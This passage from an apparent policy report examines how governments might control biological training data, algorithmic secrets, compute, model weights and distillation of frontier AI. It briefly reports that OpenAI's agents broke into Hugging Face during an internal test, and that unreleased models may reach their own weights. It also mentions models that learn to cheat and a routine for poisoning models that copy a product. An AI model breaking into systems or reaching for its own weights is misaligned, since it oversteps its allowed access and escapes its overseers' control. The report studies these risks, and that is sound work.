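This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse risky requests for further training. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights openly. That justification is weak if outsiders can easily get the excluded data. Government restrictions on the data, such as a BDL system, would strengthen it and could make some open releases safer.

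Voluntary exclusion also depends on each developer's judgement. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a viral model whose developers kept their viral data after judging the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training set infect humans. They may well be right about their own model, but Pannu told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are dangerous, so developers are making their best guess.

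### Filtering biology text from a language model

Dangerous biological knowledge also appears in published papers, which developers use to pretrain language models. A cooperative developer can remove such papers from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with risky biology and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This step took little compute and cleared nearly 92 per cent of the pretraining documents. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then picked out which of the rest to remove. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the search had flagged.

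Filtering with both stages used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train a model. Training took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so filtering took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It ran on 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge safely by using a public test of related but fairly harmless facts. A model could score 46 per cent on this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The team observed no loss of general knowledge, including in 53 subjects outside biology.

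Filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after training. The effect of filtering looks more durable here than in AISI's result for protein models, but the studies tested different abilities and shouldn't be compared directly.

The experiment has important limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection when the information is easy to find. Other research suggests filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which don't depend on precise facts. The models were also far weaker than frontier models, and nobody has shown that a much stronger model couldn't infer some of the missing knowledge. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether someone could carry out laboratory work.

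The filter was also crude. The stricter version removed more than 8 per cent of pretraining documents, presumably including a lot of ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this loss to avoid missing dangerous text, and they expect better classifiers to reduce it. The loss would matter more to a company that sells models to biologists than it did to them.

### Objections to restricting the data

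Much of the data is already public. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that a few laboratories hold most pathogen sequence and function data, but they describe sequence data as mostly open in their list of major databases. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal covers only new data, which avoids the problem of existing copies. Yassif, a biosecurity expert at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), likewise wants to manage access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years.

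That reply works only if the new data add something public data lack. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data are especially important, because it is hard to predict from genes alone how a virus will behave in a living body. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their tiers would need revision if such models proved good enough in general. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding data would limit dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

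The exclusion experiments on Evo 2 and the AISI models show that viral sequences matter, but sequences are mostly BDL-1 data and largely public. Nobody has yet published an equally clear test of how much ability the restricted functional data in BDL-3 and BDL-4 would add, so the case for controlling the top tiers rests more on biological reasoning than on measurement. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue for acting before the evidence is complete, since a government can relax a restriction later but can't take back a released dataset. This is a good argument for narrow controls on the top tiers, but a much weaker one for BDL-1, where restrictions would affect more researchers and a determined user could often find a copy elsewhere.

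Restrictions could also slow vaccine research and outbreak tracking. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, examines how the tiers might have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Some of those studies might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

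The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. As the post points out, a panel would have to decide this while the scale of the threat was still unclear, and might not have met yet. An exemption that began automatically when health authorities reported a new human pathogen would be faster. But it would reduce security somewhat, because it would permanently release data even about outbreaks that soon ended.

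Access would also be unequal. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and a well-funded university can afford compliance staff that a small laboratory can't. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. That might help small American laboratories but wouldn't guarantee access for scientists in poorer countries, including those where outbreaks begin. NIH's controls on human genetic data give some reason for concern. Its committees can take months to answer a request, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal. Deadlines and appeals would address these complaints if the government hired enough reviewers to meet the deadlines.

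*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled data can also make it harder for outside evaluators to judge what a model trained on it can do. Evaluators would need access to the restricted data as well as the model.

Tiered access to data can work alongside tiered access to the models themselves, as in NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Tiered model access would still help if the dangerous ability came from public data, at least for models whose developers had not published the weights.

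### Government action in 2025 and 2026

No government rule yet resembles the full BDL system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found in August 2026 that the United States had no federal framework for judging the risks of biological training data. The Justice Department's bulk-data rule covers human genomic data but was not written for pathogens. The national AI law that the White House proposed in March 2026 contained no biological safeguards, and a June executive order on advanced models set up only a voluntary review of cybersecurity risks.

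The closest American measure is the Commerce Department's January 2025 restriction on exports of certain high-end instruments for analysing cells and molecules, intended to limit the datasets that rival countries could generate with them. The Trump administration kept these controls. Like chip controls, they apply to physical goods, but they do not restrict data produced in the United States.

In May 2025 President Trump also ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful. The halt could reduce the supply of new BDL-4 data. The order called for new oversight rules as well, including a strategy for overseeing research without federal funding, but the White House had not published them by August 2026.

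Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in June 2026 to make biological data a strategic national resource. A national commission on biotechnology had recommended a central office to manage and secure such data. These plans could support tiered access, but could also encourage the government to produce and pool more data for American companies. The administration already aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets through its Genesis Mission. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to pair any central office with common risk tiers and to make frontier developers disclose which categories of biological data they used.

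The British Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments to use AI to defend against biological threats. Such defences would help even if a dangerous dataset had already leaked, though they could take years to build.

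## Controlling algorithms and research secrets

A company can restrict access to a dataset or model weights, but a researcher who understands a training method can explain it from memory to a new employer. This is why Sastry and colleagues rated algorithms low on detectability and excludability. A government that wants to slow the spread of new methods can help laboratories keep them secret and can punish people who steal them. It might also slow the discovery of new methods by limiting the compute for experiments.

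### How short a valuable secret can be

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The insight may concern pretraining, post-training or running a finished model. The definition excludes model weights, raw data and methods that are already public.

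The Chinchilla scaling rule is valuable, yet it fits in one sentence. As training compute grows, a developer should increase the model's parameters and its training tokens in equal proportion. An earlier rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, put most of the extra compute into parameters. Given 100 times as much compute, a developer following the earlier rule would make its model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would increase both tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 levels of compute, switching from the earlier rule to the Chinchilla rule would cut the compute needed for a given error by a factor of 3.7.

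Multi-query attention is another example. A language model processes earlier tokens through several parallel "heads", and each head normally stores its own data on every token. The insight is to have all the heads share one set, so the chip fetches much less from memory. In the original experiments, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, with almost no loss of translation quality, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025).

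A competent engineer could apply either idea after a short conversation. Other insights take up tens of thousands of lines of code and are much harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

Outsiders can also infer some insights from a product. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning, but anyone could see that longer reasoning produced better answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar results on several tests, and published its training method.

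### Security inside the laboratory

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain an insight, which they grouped into nine broad classes. Four concern software flaws, stolen credentials and weak access controls. The other five are human intelligence, network access, physical access, compromised suppliers and attacks specific to AI systems. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes both bribery and careless talk by employees at conferences or parties.

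The report sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Standard protection for accounts and devices | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
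| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a malicious insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state: 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, separate encryption for each compartment, limits on travel | Heavy |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security-cleared staff, no remote work | Severe |

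The organising principle is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that no single person or computer holds all of it. The report illustrates this with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. With no security, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the researcher gets a summary of the relevant results. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and each copy carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient. At level 5, the researcher does not know who works on the recipe and receives the summary on a physical device under two people's supervision.

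Secrecy rules hamper research because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Level 5 bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, restricts travel, and may require staff to live on site. Level 4 requires staff to report personal relationships and submit publications for review. Some of these measures would need government help and years of preparation.

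The experts largely agreed that defending against states required strong security and that it would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the insights were worth the expense, and nobody has measured how much the security would slow research. Level 3 looks like a reasonable minimum for a frontier developer, since a company could reach it and still operate like a company. Levels 4 and 5 make sense only for insights that rivals are unlikely to discover on their own within a year or two.

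### Legal tools and their record

Governments have tried to restrict algorithms before. In 1977 three MIT researchers invented the RSA encryption algorithm, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. An employee of the US National Security Agency warned a professional society that publishing such work might violate arms-export law. MIT held back copies of the paper for a few months, but *Scientific American* had already described the method, and the researchers later mailed the paper to thousands of readers.

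Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but outsiders discovered the method independently only four years after he did.

The United States had more success restricting encryption products. For much of the 1990s, American companies could usually export software only with weak 40-bit keys. A French student broke one of these keys in eight days in 1995. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. A law requiring American researchers to get a licence before publishing AI papers would probably face the same constitutional challenge. American export rules still exempt most published technology.

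China has used export law to control a company's secret algorithm. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its catalogue of restricted exports. ByteDance needed an export licence to transfer TikTok's algorithm abroad, which gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included it. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, a new American-controlled company would retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Chinese officials had described the arrangement as a licence to use the algorithm.

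The Chinese rule worked because it covered the transfer of a complete system by one company under Chinese jurisdiction. It did not stop the underlying ideas from spreading. In 2022, ByteDance engineers published a paper describing one of the company's recommendation systems. Similar rules could help a government block a company from selling its full training software to a foreign buyer, but they would do little to stop the spread of an idea that can be explained in a sentence.

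Prosecutors can charge people who steal trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In 2023 he founded a company in China to train large models, and prosecutors said the company's documents included a proposal to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

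A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

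Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received a year less a day. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars from Google, was sentenced to 18 months in 2020 but received a presidential pardon before he began serving the sentence.

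Ding's case shows how slow prosecution is. More than four years passed between his first uploads and his sentence, long enough for many AI secrets to lose their value. Prosecutors also had a record of his uploads, but explaining an idea in conversation leaves much less evidence. Trade-secret law does not stop rivals from discovering a method independently or working it out from a product they obtained lawfully.

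Companies have also protected their methods by publishing less. Google published the Transformer architecture in 2017, and every leading language-model developer built on it. By contrast, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Such delays place little burden on a company, but they do not stop departing staff from taking their knowledge of its methods with them. Several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still publish detailed reports.

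### Secrecy against outside scrutiny

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that American laboratories' algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more compute. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though he thought only dozens needed the full details of any given breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give away most of their value in an hour's conversation.

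Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they protected their secrets, but DeepSeek estimates that it is only a few months behind. Chinese researchers may have obtained leaked secrets, as he feared, found the same methods themselves, or learned from American models' outputs. Better security would help only with the leaks, and no public evidence shows how much leaks helped Chinese laboratories catch up.

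Nuclear fission research is a historical example of scientists keeping results secret. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade colleagues to withhold results, including Enrico Fermi's measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists got a less favourable result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce, though historians dispute how much difference the secrecy made. Szilard had far fewer people to persuade than an AI laboratory would today, and a world war gave them a strong reason to agree.

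Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but argues that a country is better off progressing at 90 per cent of full speed than having everything stolen. That may be right if the slowdown is only 10 per cent, but this figure is an illustration, and the restrictions at level 5 could well slow research by more.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what developers are doing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that what outsiders know about how far companies have automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. A regulator cannot set a sensible compute threshold without knowing how efficient the latest methods are, as Anthropic's December figures showed.

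Many insights also improve both capability and safety. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this insight would have been very valuable to steal before its inventors described it. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published it in 2017, and developers have since used it widely to teach models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If its inventors had kept it secret, their rivals' models might have been weaker but also harder to control.

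Strict compartments could hinder even a company's own safety staff. An investigator trying to find out why a model has learned to cheat may need to see its training data, the rewards it received and the code that connected them. Level 5 could put these in separate compartments, with no one person allowed into all of them. A government that asked for such security would need to give some safety staff and outside evaluators access across compartments, which would weaken the protection slightly. It could also let developers publish safety findings and efficiency measurements while keeping the recipes private.

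### Whether compute limits slow the search for new methods

Algorithmic research needs chips for experiments, so compute limits might slow it without anyone having to control ideas. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models with detailed technical reports. For each innovation, he estimated from the original paper the total FLOP its experiments used and the combined speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips from 2016. A modern server with eight H100s, running at 30 per cent of peak speed, could repeat them in under five hours.

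Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation. Most were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check that the results matched without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's memory over many chips, was tested on hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have developed under two different caps. One limited total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and the other limited hardware to eight H100s. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Because of this result, Barnett has doubts about relying on compute caps alone. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival countries.

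The study's most important limitation is that it counts only reported experiments. A team may try many ideas before one works, and papers rarely include the failures. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though careful researchers might have managed with less. The compute used per innovation, excluding cases where it was negligible, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the true totals were ten times higher, researchers would have reached each level of compute use about two and a half years earlier than the trend suggests. Failures matter less under a cap on hardware, since researchers could run the extra experiments one after another, which would take more time but not more hardware.

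The estimates also omit the compute used for earlier work that an innovation built on and for most later tests at larger scale. Some papers lack the detail needed to calculate compute. The sample covers neither post-training nor the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also overstates the Chinese contribution, because DeepSeek tends to cite its own work and developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. However, researchers with less compute would probably stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that need less compute to test.

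Compute caps may also have more effect in the future. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation that requires training will use about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels could slow research while allowing developers far more compute than the two caps Barnett examined.

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the main ones saved. They began with Ho and colleagues' estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gain, they removed modern components from small Transformers and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same error. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

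Most of the remaining gain appeared only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at reaching a fairly high error and 29 times more efficient at reaching a lower error, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave a 352-fold advantage. Switching to the Chinchilla rule contributed another factor of 3.7.

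Their total extrapolated gain was 3,360-fold, of which the two scale-dependent changes together supplied about 1,309-fold. Because efficiency gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms:

ln(1,309) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 88 per cent.

At only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might have been as little as 20-fold.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either curve would become enormous at the scale of 2023 models. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the 88 per cent figure, because the two changes still supplied most of the measured gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25 per cent. But their total gain is smaller than Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5, and they did not test better training data or any advance after 2023.

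Sanderson and colleagues similarly distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which provide most of their benefit in large models. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. Two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation (which stabilises training) and an improved way of encoding word order, each reduced it by less than a factor of two.

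Their own experiments only partly support this. Multi-query attention and another compute-dependent method made training less efficient in a model of 50 million parameters and made little difference at 110 million, but the team could not afford to test them at the scale where they should help. Three supposedly compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods therefore look less distinct than their names imply.

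The findings of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues can both be true because the compute needed to invent a method can differ from the scale at which it helps most. The Transformer could have been developed under either of Barnett's caps, but its largest gains appeared only when developers trained much bigger models. Researchers under a strict cap could still have invented it, but they would have had less reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Discovering the Chinchilla rule took more than 400 training runs, but anyone can now use it without repeating them.

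Compute limits are therefore likely to delay the discovery of some of the most valuable methods without delaying many smaller ones. They lose much of this effect if the methods leak, because a thief doesn't have to repeat the experiments. So a government that limits a rival's chips has more reason to protect its own laboratories' secrets. Chip limits also make theft less useful, since a stolen method is of limited use to someone without the chips to run it.

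Covert projects remain a concern. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days, about 77 times the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. Its owner could benefit fully from every scale-dependent method already in public use, and compute limits would mainly make it harder to discover new ones.

### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing published research from its code and data rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated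 AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026).

Automation would make compute a tighter limit on algorithmic research in one respect. A laboratory today may be short of good researchers, but one with AI researchers could copy them until it ran out of chips. By the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, half of a 1,000-chip cluster could run about 125,000 copies, each producing a million tokens a day. The copies would share the other 500 chips for their experiments, with one chip for every 250 copies, so they would have far more ideas than they could test.

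But they might also need fewer tests. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the fixed supply of compute and the time needed to train each new model as the two main obstacles to rapid progress from software alone. It finds plausible ways around both. For example, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In its model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce much better ones within months, even without more chips. AI researchers would also be well suited to finding faster versions of existing mathematics, like the quarter of Barnett's innovations that needed almost no computation, because software can check the results automatically.

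The extent to which compute controls would restrain automated research depends on which effect is stronger. Barnett's figures describe human researchers who had plenty of compute, so they are a weak guide to automated research. A regulator could learn more from a company's records of how many experiments its AI researchers run and how much each experiment improves efficiency.

Automation would also change what laboratories need to protect. If rivals' AI systems can rediscover a method in weeks, keeping it secret won't delay them much. The weights of a model that can do AI research would become more important to protect, because a thief with enough chips could use the model to produce new insights as well as copy old ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI assistants with broad access to a company's code can already reveal information to staff who aren't meant to have it.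 But fewer people would need to know each secret, and a laboratory can record what AI systems do in its research far more thoroughly than it could monitor human staff.

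## Controlling trained models and the firms that hold them

A model's weights hold the results of the compute, data and research that went into training it. Anyone who copies the weights gets those results without repeating the work, so a government has good reason to control the model as well as its inputs. The government can also test what the model does, however little the developer spent on training. But most of this control lasts only while a single company has the weights.

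### Testing a model's capability

A compute threshold can miss a small model that is unusually good at something. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A test of coding ability would have caught it, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that the model would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that the governor vetoed that month.

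President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses capability in this way. Officials must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Developers can then give the government access up to 30 days before their other partners, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. In practice the government seems to have gone further. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, which developers can't prepare to meet.

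Anthropic proposed a more explicit standard in a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Under it, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would still have to predict the harm from test results, and experts could disagree widely about the prediction.

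If dangerous capabilities trigger regulation, developers also have a reason not to look for them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. The problem is smaller when outsiders do the testing, but they can't test every model and need a simpler measure, such as compute or the developer's spending, to decide which ones to test. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage after thresholds than as a replacement for them.

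### Why rules on release come too late

Sastry and colleagues expect any frontier AI regime to include deployment rules, but argue that these rules are not enough on their own. Regulators would struggle to find every small cluster running a model, and a single use can do damage far away, for example if a model designs a pathogen and the design spreads. Models can also be dangerous before release, because they may be able to reach the company's private code and even their own weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

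*Certified Safe* (2024) adds that theft is possible as soon as training starts, so protection has to begin by then. But rules on development are not enough either, because a company could pass inspection with a well-behaved model, reverse the safety training to improve performance, and sell the more dangerous version.

A paper from the Hoover Institution offers a more pessimistic view of regulating development. It argues that rules on domestic uses of AI are broadly feasible, but that traditional regulation works much less well on frontier development, partly because compliance is hard to verify. That concern is fair for secret and foreign projects, though rules on domestic use wouldn't stop those either.

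### Securing the weights

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) calls weights the "crown jewels" of frontier AI companies. Toner leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the original team or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost, and can modify the model freely.

Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it easier to protect than an algorithmic secret that fits in a sentence. Copying 4 terabytes takes about nine hours at 1 gigabit per second, but 37 days if the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Anthropic has used limits on outgoing traffic since 2025. Such limits do not stop an insider from taking a copy out on a hard drive.

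Nearly all the regulatory frameworks compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* require security measures such as protecting model weights. But Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, finds the security requirements in the California and New York laws too abstract, and suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to issue binding directives, as another agency already does for pipelines and railways.

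Withholding a model also makes it more attractive to steal. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release in April 2026. Lohn points out that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

Improving security can slow a developer down. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. A company under more competitive pressure might not wait. If the weights are stolen, the owner can't recall or disable them, and may never learn who has copies.

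### Limiting who may use a model

A company that keeps its weights private can sell access to the model while logging requests, refusing some of them and closing accounts. It can also start with a small group of users, as Anthropic did when it gave cyber defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

Governments can also control a model through the firm that holds it. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order was crude, but Anthropic could carry it out, whereas the developer of an open-weight model could not cut off users who already have the weights.

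Cloud companies could also keep records of the models their customers run and enforce rules on their use. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this would miss open-weight models running elsewhere. Such oversight would also intrude more on privacy than monitoring training does, because users' requests can reveal a great deal about them.

### Distillation

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is over competitors who distil a company's models in breach of its terms of service.

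In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what each company wanted. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot wanted tool use and the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and could then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns, and the White House made its own accusation against China in April.

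The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. One commercial proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. Anthropic has since tightened its identity checks and trained classifiers to detect this kind of copying. Lohn says leaked Anthropic code also revealed a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. Toner warns that strict defences are likely to block some legitimate customers.

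Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation helped. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining data. That is far too little to give a model its general knowledge, but a lot for post-training. This estimate fits Toner's view that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages but cannot reproduce a whole model. She thinks distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and that several other factors are at least as important, including their own innovation and other kinds of theft.

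The Republican chairs of two House committees took a stronger view in a joint report in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee version lists as a finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner's estimate is easier to defend, because the companies' figures count exchanges and do not measure how much the exchanges improved any model.

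American law may not prohibit distillation. Lohn says it is uncertain whether the statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage apply. In April, senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which he thinks might help but might be weaker than its title implies.

The Just Security article proposes sanctions in three steps. The Commerce Department would first put the three companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. If they continued, the president would stop American cloud companies from renting them compute for training, and would sanction the individuals and proxy services involved. The last step would block nearly all dealings with the companies. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before.

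The Entity List's record is not encouraging. Commerce added Zhipu, the Chinese developer also called Z.ai, in January 2025. Less than two years later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the American standards institute NIST identified a Zhipu model as the best open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. Toner prefers measures that would also help against other threats, such as antitrust guidance that lets AI companies share information about attacks. Such measures would be worth having even if distillation mattered little.

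### Open weights

In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer is a competitor, but NIST's assessment gives the comparison some support. If the comparison is right, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before anyone could download a similar model. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

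Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so testing beforehand is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. Later tests can still warn defenders. Testers should also examine the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

The American government cannot make a Chinese company test a model before release or keep its weights private, but it has authority over American companies that use the model. The House chairmen's investigation showed how widely these companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six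 months. The investigation also covered Anysphere, whose Composer 2 coding model was developed from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

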